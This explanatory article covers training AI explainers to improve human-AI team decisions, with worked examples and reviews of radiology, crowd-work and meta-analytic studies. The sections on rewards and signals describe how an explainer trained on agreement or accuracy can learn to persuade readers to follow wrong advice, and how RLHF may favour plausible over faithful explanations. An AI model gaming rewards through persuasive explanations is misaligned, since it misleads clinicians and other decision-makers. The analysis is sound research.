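# Training AI systems to produce explanations that improve human-AI team performance

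## What does it mean for an explanation to improve a human-AI team?

AI systems advise people on many decisions that people still make themselves. For example, a diagnostic model suggests what is wrong with a patient, and a clinician looks at the same scan, weighs the suggestion and makes the diagnosis. The system can also give the clinician an explanation, such as reasons, supporting evidence, highlighted regions of the image or a list of features to check. Designers of explainable AI have long hoped that explanations would help people accept good advice and catch bad advice. More recently, some researchers have begun to train models for this purpose. They collect evidence of what people decide after reading an explanation and adjust the model that writes the explanations so that people decide better.

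The clinician and the diagnostic model form a human-AI team, in which an AI system advises and a person makes the final decision. The explainer is the model that writes or selects the explanation. It can be the diagnostic model itself or a separate one. The reader is whoever sees the explanation and then decides. In this example the reader is the clinician, though in some training set-ups a second model stands in for the person. Team performance is the quality of the final decisions, measured against the correct answer or against a payoff (a hospital may want a missed cancer penalized more heavily than an unnecessary biopsy). It does not include how much the clinician trusts the system or enjoys using it.

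### Three baselines

How much an explanation improves a team's performance depends on what the team is compared with. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 patient cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and asked for a diagnosis in free text. One group worked without AI. The other three groups saw either a diagnosis with little or no explanation from GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points above those who worked alone and 7.2 points above those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

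The 12.2 points are the team's gain over the person alone. That gain shows that the assistance as a whole is worth having, but not that the explanation contributed to it, because a person who is weaker than the AI will improve just by copying its answers.

Measuring what an explanation contributes requires a comparison with people who see only the AI's answer, and the 7.2 points come from roughly that comparison. The AI's answers also need to be the same in both groups, but in this experiment they differed. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it did not, and the explanation should get no credit for that net difference of one case in 20. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were uniformly right or uniformly wrong across the groups, the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this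 filter also removes cases where the assistance made a larger difference, and a regression that controlled for the correctness of the advice still favoured the reasoning. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the AI's answer and reasoning together helped, but weaker evidence that the text of the explanation did.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports a similar comparison with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions, and by 4.4 points when they saw both predictions and image-based explanations. The explanations therefore accounted for only about 1.5 points of the gain, which is small relative to the uncertainty in either estimate (95% intervals of 0.5 to 5.2 and 2.0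 to 6.9 points).

A tougher baseline than the answer alone also shows the person how confident the AI is, and an explanation that doesn't improve on this baseline is hard to justify. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) argues for it on the grounds that most models can produce a confidence score that tracks their real chance of error, and that seeing how uncertain a prediction is can help people make better decisions.

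The remaining baseline is the AI alone. If a team beats it, the person must be contributing something the AI lacks. In one of the earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues tabulate, people trying to spot deceptive reviews were 51.1% accurate alone and 74.6% accurate with a model's help, but the model alone was 87.0% accurate. Removing the person from that team would have improved its accuracy.

Complementarity means that a human-AI team performs better than both the person alone and the AI alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it using loss, a measure of error. On a given task and dataset, the team's loss must be lower than both the person's and the AI's. Complementarity is a yes-or-no property of a team on a particular set of cases, so the same clinician and model could have it on one hospital's scans but not on another's.

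A team can outperform both the person and the AI working alone, which is called complementarity, without any explanation, as happened in the experiments of Bansal and colleagues. An explanation can also improve a team that still performs worse than the AI alone. This improvement is still valuable because law or ethics may require a person to make the decision, even when the AI alone would be more accurate.

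### Useful, plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is useful if it leads the reader to a better decision. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, take this standard from statistical decision theory. The reader sees a case and an explanation and picks an action, which a utility function scores against the truth. The explanation's value is the expected score of the actions people take after reading it. For a yes-or-no question with one point for a correct answer, that is the share of readers who answer correctly. Usefulness depends on the reader as well as the text, so a list of warning signs that helps a junior doctor avoid a mistake may not help a specialist.

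Two older standards for explanations, plausibility and faithfulness, are easily confused with improving team performance. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. An explanation can be plausible under the definition in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) even if the model's answer is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful.

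Suppose the diagnostic model has learned to predict pneumonia largely from a small mark that portable X-ray machines leave on the image, because hospitals use those machines on sicker patients. An explanation that describes a cloudy patch in the lower left lung is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation that names the mark is faithful and useful, even though it is medically implausible, because the clinician then knows to ignore the model's advice. A complete printout of the model's internal numbers would be faithful but useless to a clinician. Pointing out a hairline fracture can be useful even if the model never used the fracture, since the clinician can confirm it on the image.

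The explanation in the fracture example helps because the clinician can check it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation helps only when it lets the person verify the proposed answer, and that otherwise it tends to make people trust the AI whether or not it is right.

The three standards differ in how easily someone training an explainer can measure them. Usefulness can be counted, given enough readers and known correct answers. Plausibility is even easier to measure, since one only has to ask people what they find convincing. Faithfulness is harder because nobody observes the model's reasoning process directly. Researchers use various proxies, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that their results can change with the task and the model. Training can also produce plausibility by default. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable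 NLP Systems* observes that an explainer trained on human-written explanations learns to write what people would write, and nothing ties its text to the computation behind the answer.

### Persuading the reader and informing the reader

A reader over-relies on an AI by following its recommendation when it is wrong, and under-relies by rejecting it when it is right. These definitions apply to single cases, in line with *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) apply the terms to totals instead, so a reader over-relies by following the AI more often than it is right. But readers who follow the AI equally often can make different numbers of correct decisions. In the paper's example, the AI is right on 7 of 10 cases and the reader follows it on 7 of 10. Every decision is correct if the reader follows exactly the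 7 right recommendations, but only 4 are if the reader follows all 3 wrong ones and 4 of the right ones.

The same point in general form needs two numbers. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and an AI that is right 80% of the time. Let a be the share of cases in which the reader follows the AI when it is right, and b the share in which the reader follows it when it is wrong. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation always yields the correct one. So the final decision is correct either because the reader followed right advice or because the reader overrode wrong advice:

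team accuracy = 0.8a + 0.2(1 − b)

This example compares three versions of the same system over 1,000 scans, of which the AI gets 800 right and 200 wrong. The rates are invented.

| What the reader sees | a | b | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.90 | 0.70 | 80 | 140 | 78% |
| Answer with a persuasive explanation | 0.98 | 0.95 | 16 | 190 | 79.4% |
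| Answer with a discriminating explanation | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80 | 60 | 86% |

The persuasive explanation makes the reader agree with nearly everything the AI recommends. Because the AI is usually right, this removes more errors of underreliance (64) than it adds of overreliance (50), for a net reduction of 14 errors. The discriminating explanation doesn't change how the reader treats correct advice, but it cuts the number of wrong recommendations the reader accepts from 140 to 60. Both explanations improve on the answer-only baseline, but only the discriminating one makes the team more accurate than the AI alone.

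The team scores above 80% only if the overrides that fix an error outnumber the overrides that create one, so 0.2(1 − b) must be larger than 0.8(1 − a). This means the reader has to reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which they reject right advice. With the answer only, the rates are 30% and 10%, a ratio of three, and the team falls 2 points short of the AI. If an explanation halves both rates, the ratio is still three and the shortfall is 1 point. If it cuts both rates by nine tenths, the shortfall is 0.2 points. Persuasion that reduces good and bad overrides in the same proportion can therefore bring this team closer to the AI's accuracy but never above it. At the limit, where a and b both equal 1, the reader accepts all the advice and the team is exactly as accurate as the AI. The same persuasion would lower the 86% team's accuracy towards 80%.

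Schoeffer and colleagues prove a related result for readers who cannot tell right advice from wrong, so that a and b are equal. These readers' expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of advice they follow, and for any AI that does better than chance, it never exceeds the AI's own accuracy. We therefore cannot tell from accuracy alone which kind of improvement an explanation produced. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates the two causes, using a perfectly rational decision-maker as the benchmark. One is the loss from following the AI too much or too little, and the other is the loss from failing to tell cases apart.

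Real data can resemble the persuasive row. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised people's accuracy by about 2.9 percentage points. With explanations, people followed right advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%, and overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%, though the latter change was too small to distinguish from noise. At 75% accuracy the break-even ratio is three, but people who saw explanations rejected wrong advice only about one and a half times as often as right advice. Even the best-performing group was right only 66.9% of the time, well below the AI's 75%.

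### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning is the main technique for training an explainer towards a particular row of that table. The model produces an output, a scoring rule assigns it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. In Shu and colleagues' version, the model writes eight explanations for the same case, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Their objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Reinforcement learning is attractive because nobody has to write example explanations for the model to copy, but what the model learns depends on the reward.

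People are too slow and expensive to score every output during training, so researchers usually use a learned reward model. They collect a limited set of human judgments, fit a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people typically compare two outputs and pick the one they prefer. The reward model learns to score outputs so that a larger gap between two scores means people are more likely to prefer the higher-scoring one. A reward model can also be fitted to other data, such as the decisions people made after reading an explanation. In either case, the reward model only approximates how people respond, and training will reinforce outputs it overrates as readily as outputs it scores correctly.

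The choice of what to record affects faithfulness as well as usefulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that the objectives of RLHF could work against faithful explanations.

For usefulness, we can calculate the effect of a reward from the table. If the reward is the share of cases in which the reader agrees with the AI, 0.8a + 0.2b, the answer alone scores 86%, the persuasive explanation 97.4% and the discriminating explanation 78%. Training would then favour the persuasive explanation and rank the best explanation below no explanation. A reward for correct decisions ranks the discriminating explanation first, but it still scores the persuasive explanation 1.4 points above the answer alone. If the model produces persuasive wording before it produces anything that helps readers catch errors, training will reinforce the persuasion.

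## Do explanations help the team when they were not trained to?

Most explanations people see today come from methods that don't take into account what readers then decide. Some highlight the words or image regions that most influenced a model's answer. Language models write out reasons when asked. In experiments, such explanations sometimes help, but more often teams do little better with them than with the AI's answer alone. If they reliably helped, there would be little point in training an explainer on its readers' decisions.

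### A test with evenly matched partners

In most earlier experiments the AI was far more accurate than the people it advised, so explanations could raise people's accuracy just by persuading them to follow the AI. Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing questions on which people and the AI did about equally well. Some crowd workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 per condition remained after screening. On the reviews, an extra bonus started at 90% accuracy, which nobody could reach by copying the AI.

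Every assisted group saw the AI's answer and confidence, and one group saw nothing else. A second group also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the answer. A third saw highlights in two colours, one for words that supported the answer and one for words that counted against it. A fourth saw the highlights against the answer only when the AI's confidence was below its median. For the LSAT questions, a researcher wrote short arguments to replace the highlights, because no automated method produced reasonable arguments.

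On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when shown the AI's answer and confidence. Adding one-colour highlights gave 88%, a difference well within the noise. No form of explanation significantly improved on showing the answer and confidence alone in any of the three tasks. Highlights chosen by a person were not significantly better than automated ones, although participants rated them as more useful.

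On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, the averages were flat because gains and losses roughly cancelled out. People who saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, highlights improved accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those errors unaided and so learned to discount the AI.

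The two-colour highlights for low-confidence cases were meant to fix this problem. They made people agree with the AI less often on those cases, but accuracy didn't rise significantly. This may be because the low-confidence half of the reviews contained 18 of the AI's correct answers as well as seven of its eight errors. A reader who simply trusts the AI less on all 25 of those reviews will reject correct answers as well as wrong ones.

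### Pooling the experiments

One experiment with crowd workers can't settle the question, but a meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It reported each result as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in units of standard deviation (0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium). Human-AI teams scored 0.64 above people working alone but 0.23 below the better of the person and the AI.

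Explanations made almost no difference in either comparison. Against the better partner, the 142 results from teams with explanations averaged −0.25, and the 228 from teams without them averaged −0.21. Against people alone, the averages were 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on whether the person or the AI is better at the task and how the work is divided.

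In this analysis, I², the share of the variation between results that chance doesn't account for, was 97.7%. When results differ this much, their average is weak evidence about any particular explanation. The analysis also groups highlighted words and written arguments together, and the teams with explanations often worked on different tasks from the teams without. It is good evidence that adding some kind of explanation doesn't reliably help, but it doesn't show whether a particular kind would.

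The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. On average, teams beat both partners by 0.46 when the person was stronger, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and participant pool across tasks and kept the AI's accuracy at 73%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers guess that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own judgement. If so, whether an explanation is useful could depend on how good the reader is at the task.

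Nearly all of those experiments predate the wide use of language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code newer experiments, all on generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall results barely changed, with teams scoring 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better partner. But this time, teams with explanations gained significantly more over people alone than teams without them (p = 0.002).

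That is encouraging, but when the AI is the stronger partner, persuading people to follow it can also produce this kind of gain. Vaccaro and colleagues report the link only for gains over people alone, and just 171 of the 1,955 results allowed a comparison with the better partner. They call the finding exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Recent trials

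The radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues is the strongest recent evidence for explanations, although it is unclear how much of the gain came from GPT-4's better answers. Its data on wrong advice are also fairly reassuring. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short justification, accepted a wrong first choice 80.0% of the time. So longer explanations did not always lead to more overreliance, and the format seems to have mattered a great deal. These percentages rest on few cases, since GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each group.

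Other medical studies found less benefit. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image regions behind it, but the second increase was not statistically significant. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs of faces found AI support useful, although it had a limited effect on their diagnoses.

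A cleaner way to isolate the explanation's effect is to show people the AI's answer first, record their decision, and then add the explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used this design with visual reasoning puzzles. When the AI was wrong, people were right 33.67% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. One weakness of this design is that people may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given.

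Making explanations more persuasive doesn't seem to help. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared neutral explanations with ones designed to persuade. Of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction, 24 were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones, though this analysis was exploratory. We also can't count on stronger models to write useful explanations by default. Shu and colleagues found that when people made decisions from frontier models' explanations, their accuracy was close to chance.

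### What an explanation can add

Why would an explanation help radiologists but do nothing for people reading beer reviews? Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, approach this by asking how much an explanation could help a perfect decision-maker. This ideal reasoner knows how often every possible combination of scan, recommendation and explanation goes with disease, and always picks the action with the highest expected score. Write R(V) for its average score when it sees information V:

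R(V) = average over v of [ max over a of E(u(a, s) | v) ]

Here v is the information in one case, s is the truth (disease or no disease), a is an action, and u(a, s) is the score for taking that action when the truth is s. For each v, the reasoner works out the expected score of every action and takes the one with the highest.

Let X be the scan, Y the AI's recommendation and Z the explanation. Software computes Z from X and Y, so anyone who knows X and Y and can reason perfectly could work out Z themselves. Seeing it doesn't change the probability of disease, so it doesn't change the best action or the score:

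R(X, Y, Z) = R(X, Y)

An ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation computed from information they already have. If they see everything the model sees, they gain nothing from its recommendation either. An explanation could add new information if it drew on, say, an earlier scan the clinician had never seen.

Real clinicians benefit from advice because they don't extract everything a scan contains. Guo and colleagues describe two ways an explanation can help them. If a clinician perceives the information in the scan imprecisely, the explanation can put part of it in a form that takes less effort to use. If a clinician has the right beliefs but chooses badly, perhaps for lack of time, the explanation can help them judge how likely the recommendation is to be right. In both cases, the clinician needs some relevant knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about scans or the AI has no basis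 for judging a heat map, and could only use a direct statement such as the probability that the AI is correct.

Guo and colleagues turn this into several measures. The table applies them to an invented example in which the score is the percentage of correct diagnoses. Always answering "no tumour" would score 60, perfect use of the explanation alone would score 80, and perfect use of the scan would score 95. H stands for the decisions that clinicians make without the explanation. An ideal reasoner that saw only those decisions would score 85, or 86 if it also saw the explanation. The clinicians themselves score 84 without the explanation and 87 with it.

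| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value: the most anyone could gain from the case | R(X) − R(nothing) | 95 − 60 = 35 |
| Share of that value in the explanation itself | R(Z) − R(nothing) | 80 − 60 = 20 |
| Human-complementary value: what people's decisions still miss | R(X) − R(H) | 95 − 85 = 10 |
| Share of that value in the explanation itself | R(H, Z) − R(H) | 86 − 85 = 1 |
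| Behavioural value: what people actually gain | score with Z − score without Z | 87 − 84 = 3 |

The explanation in this example has a value of 20, but the clinicians were already using nearly all of that information, so its complementary value, which is what it adds to the information their decisions convey, is only 1 point. Its behavioural value can still be 3 points if it draws their attention to something they had overlooked in the scan. Researchers need an experiment that randomly assigns who sees the explanation to measure the behavioural value. They can estimate the other values beforehand from labelled cases, along with a sample of unaided decisions for the complementary value.

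Guo and colleagues reanalysed the review data from Bansal's experiment and found that most of the explanations had a complementary value of about zero, meaning that people could already see what the highlights pointed to. The measured effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points, and the researchers argue that their method would have predicted this failure before anyone ran the study. They contrast it with an experiment on spotting deceptive hotel reviews, where people did poorly unaided and the explanations contained information they had missed. Highlighting the most influential words raised accuracy there by 10 points (95% interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8.

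Highlighting random words also raised accuracy on the hotel reviews, by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, so they probably worked by making people readier to follow an AI that was much more accurate than they were. If so, a good part of the 10 points came from persuasion too. Comparing real explanations with meaningless ones that look the same is an easy way to test for this, but few of the experiments in this section did so.

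### Explanations that the reader can check

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues more specifically that explanations should help when they let a person check the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or take the AI's word for it. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds to see whether the answer is right. The AI does the slow search and the person only has to check the result, so together they can do better than either one alone.

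Checking an explanation often works in one direction only. If the path drawn through a maze crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but the maze may still have another way through. A small change to the question can also remove the benefit. If the task is to say which of three exits is nearest, the person would need to see the shortest path to each exit, not just to one. Highlighted text has the same limits. A sentence from a trusted source that gives Einstein's birthplace is enough to confirm where he was born, but a few phrases of praise in a film review don't show that the whole review is positive.

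Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from published studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. The team outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone in all five tasks where people could check the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, which include Bansal's sentiment and LSAT tasks, teams also outperformed both without explanations.

The pattern is striking, but the two researchers sorted the studies themselves, when the results were already public. The tasks also differ in ways other than checkability. In many of the 21 failures the AI was much better than the person, which makes it hard for any team to outperform the AI alone. A fair test would vary only how easily people can check the answer.

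Some later evidence only partly fits the argument. A person could in principle confirm the answers to the reasoning puzzles, yet explanations didn't help. Readers need the skill and patience to check an answer, and Fok and Weld accept that they need enough knowledge to recognise a correct solution. Few people seem to try checking. When Bansal and colleagues read participants' comments, they found that only 17 people (5%) described using the explanation to check the AI's reasoning.

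*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI built to make its answers easy to check. The AI answered dermatology questions and cited passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The 46 physicians answered first, then saw the AI's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and decided again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones. No group saw the AI's answer without the citations, so we can't say how much of the improvement the citations produced.

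The citations carried useful information. The AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source, and on 65.8% of the questions where they didn't. Physicians who had started with a wrong answer adopted the AI's correct one 76.9% of the time if they judged that a source supported it, and 34.0% of the time if they judged that none did. But when the AI was wrong, physicians were misled by sources that seemed to support it. Those who were initially right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 cases when a source did.

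These numbers are small, and a physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its sources generously. Still, the result shows a limit of the maze comparison. Tracing a path through a maze proves that the path exists, but confirming that a textbook passage agrees with the AI's answer doesn't prove that the passage applies to the patient. A reader can check the passage carefully and still become more confident in a wrong answer.

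Guo and colleagues object to the verifiability argument because an explanation can help without letting anyone confirm the answer. For instance, it can warn people that the model is unreliable, which prompts them to rely on what they know themselves. Fok and Weld allow for a similar benefit, since an explanation can expose a bad reason, like the X-ray machine's mark in the pneumonia example. But they think such obvious cases are rare, because a model often makes a bad decision for a credible reason. They also note that a model with a bad reason may still be right.

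Verifiability therefore seems to be a useful guide to which explanations will help people catch errors, but not a requirement for every useful explanation. A designer also can't learn from it what a particular group of readers will miss or misjudge. To find that out, Guo and colleagues recommend first recording what people decide without explanations. They then recommend choosing the explanations that add most to those decisions.

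## Which human signals show that an explanation was useful?

Recording people's decisions is one way to find out whether an explanation helped them. A hospital could also ask clinicians which explanation they prefer, count how often they accept the AI's diagnosis, or time their decisions. Anyone who trains an explainer has to turn at least one of these measurements into a reward, and the explanation that scores best can depend on which measurement is used.

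| Signal | What it measures | What it costs | How it can rise without better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, or choice between two explanations | What people like or believe helps them | Seconds per judgment, with no correct answer needed | Fluent, confident or pleasing text |
| Agreement with the AI | Willingness to follow advice | Almost nothing | Persuasion, whether or not the advice is right |
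| Correct decision | Team performance | Known answers and a great many decisions | Not easily, but persuasion can raise it when the AI is more accurate than the reader |
| Change from an earlier decision | The effect of whatever the reader saw in between | Two decisions per case | Careless first answers, or a count that includes changes for the worse |
| Stated probability, scored against the outcome | How close the reader's belief is to the truth | Known answers and readers who can state probabilities | Beliefs that improve without changing any decision |
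| Success on later cases without help | What the reader learned | A second set of cases | Shortcuts that happen to fit the test cases |
| Time spent | Attention, difficulty and length of text, mixed together | Almost nothing | Longer or more confusing text |

### Agreement and correct decisions

Agreement is easy to collect because the software already stores the recommendation and the person's choice, and measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answer. But in the invented scan example, the persuasive explanation produces more agreement than the discriminating one (97.4% against 78%) and lower accuracy (79.4% against 86%).

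Experiments also show that an explanation can make people agree with an AI more often without making them significantly more accurate, so agreement alone doesn't show that the explanation was useful. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted either whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. People who saw a neutrally worded explanation followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction, but they were not significantly more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra agreement was with the AI's wrong predictions.

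Correct decisions are the signal closest to the purpose of a human-AI team. Measuring them requires known answers, so researchers usually test people on old cases or wait until the outcome is known. When the AI is usually right, an explainer can still earn some reward for accuracy just by persuading people to accept the AI's advice. Rewarding the explainer only on cases where the AI is wrong would let it get a perfect score by making readers reject all of the AI's advice, and the team in the example would then be right on just 20% of scans. It is better to reward performance on both right and wrong advice and report the results for each separately.

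### How many decisions it takes

One correct decision says very little about an explanation, because the reader might have been right without it. Suppose people are right 60% of the time with one style of explanation and 65% of the time with another. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The usual approximation for comparing two proportions gives the number of decisions needed in each group:

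n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. The second bracket measures how much right-or-wrong answers vary by chance, and the 0.05 is the gap the researcher hopes to detect. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a small improvement takes many decisions. Detecting a larger rise, from 60% to 70%, would take only about 360 decisions per group.

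The 1,470 decisions also have to be independent, which in practice would mean 1,470 different people. Ten decisions from one person contain less information than ten decisions from ten people, since someone who is good at the task will tend to get most of them right. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* gives the standard correction, which multiplies the sample size by

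D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ says how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' results) to 1 (identical). *The Saskatchewan rural health study* applied the same correction to people who shared a household. If each person makes ten decisions and ρ is 0.1, D is 1.9, and the researcher needs about 2,800 decisions from 280 people in each group.

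Over four months, Shu and colleagues had 2,452 unpaid volunteers judge whether short texts came from a person or an AI, each time with an explanation that listed features to look for. The volunteers made 21,263 decisions. That would be plenty for comparing two styles of explanation, but there were so many texts and explanations that each pair of text and explanation received only 3.9 decisions on average.

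Four decisions are far too few to judge a single explanation. Suppose readers are right 65% of the time with one explanation and 60% with another, and four people try each. The better explanation produces more correct decisions only 42% of the time, the two tie 28% of the time, and the worse one produces more 30% of the time. Training on decisions therefore requires pooling evidence across many explanations, for instance by fitting a human response model, which predicts how people will decide after reading a given explanation.

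In the scan example, agreement is much less noisy than accuracy, so researchers may be tempted to measure it instead. Adding the persuasive explanation to the answer raises agreement from 86% to 97.4%, which a study could detect with only about 90 decisions per group. It raises accuracy from 78% to 79.4%, but detecting that change would take about 13,400 decisions per group. A small study would therefore probably find a clear rise in agreement and no detectable change in accuracy. A modest experiment can still detect an explanation that helps a lot. The discriminating explanation raises accuracy from 78% to 86%, which would take about 360 decisions per group to detect.

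### Change from an earlier decision

Recording each person's decision before and after the explanation, as in the experiment with visual puzzles, removes some of the noise, because differences in people's ability and in case difficulty largely cancel out. The natural score is +1 for a change from wrong to right, −1 for a change from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy.

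*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) used this two-step procedure with 283 people, who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. After each first answer, people saw a suggestion from an AI that was right on 11 of 15 cases. Three groups also saw which facts about the student had most influenced the suggestion, shown as highlights, a bar chart or text. People's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, averaged over all groups. Because the suggestion and the explanation appeared together, the 6.8-point gain can't be attributed to the explanations alone.

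When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. A count of changed minds would treat both kinds of switch as successes. Written explanations would do very well on such a count. Among people with no AI experience, those who read written explanations switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. These figures come from a descriptive analysis of a small subgroup, but they suggest that the explanations persuaded newcomers without helping them tell good suggestions from bad ones.

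Spillner and colleagues also found that the longer people spent on a first answer, the less likely they were to give it up, which suggests that they become attached to it. People who know they will get a second attempt might also try less hard on the first, which would exaggerate the improvement. The results may therefore not apply to a clinic where the AI's diagnosis is on the screen from the start.

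Researchers can measure what Guo and colleagues call behavioural value by randomly assigning who sees the explanation. This method avoids these problems because nobody has to commit to an answer beforehand, but it again means comparing different people, which adds noise.

### Stated probabilities

A yes-or-no decision doesn't show how confident a reader is. Suppose a patient has a tumour, and an explanation raises a clinician's confidence that the scan shows one from 55% to 75%. The diagnosis may stay the same even though the clinician's belief is now more accurate. Researchers can record this change by asking for a probability and scoring it once they know the answer.

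The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to what turned out to be true. A clinician who states probability q for a tumour scores ln q if there is a tumour and ln(1 − q) if there isn't. Assigning 100% to the right answer scores 0, the maximum. Assigning it 50% scores −0.69, and assigning it 10% scores −2.30.

This score rewards honesty. Say that the clinician really believes the probability is p but is free to state any q. The score they should expect is

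S(q) = p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its slope is

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q)

The slope is positive when q is below p, zero when q equals p, and negative when q is above p. The expected score is therefore highest when the clinician states exactly what they believe. *Heckerthoughts* (2023) defines a proper scoring rule as one under which an expert does best by reporting their actual beliefs.

A simpler rule would pay people in proportion to the probability they gave to the right answer, but it encourages them to exaggerate their confidence. The table shows the expected payment under each rule for a clinician who believes there is a 70% chance of a tumour.

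| Stated probability of a tumour | Expected payment: the probability itself | Expected payment: its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.58 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.66 | −0.76 |
| 99% | 0.70 | −1.39 |

The clinician scores best under the simple rule by claiming to be certain, but under the logarithmic rule the penalty for claiming 99% is more than twice the penalty for reporting their true confidence.

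The logarithmic score also limits what persuasion can achieve. When the AI is right on 80% of scans, readers who always state 65% confidence in its answer average −0.55, those who always state 80% average −0.50, and those who always state 95% average −0.64. An explainer can therefore gain a little by persuading readers to raise their confidence to the AI's true accuracy, but it loses by pushing them further. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these readers, because they all follow the AI on every scan and are right 80% of the time. Readers who state 90% confidence when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong average −0.19, far better than any constant level of confidence.

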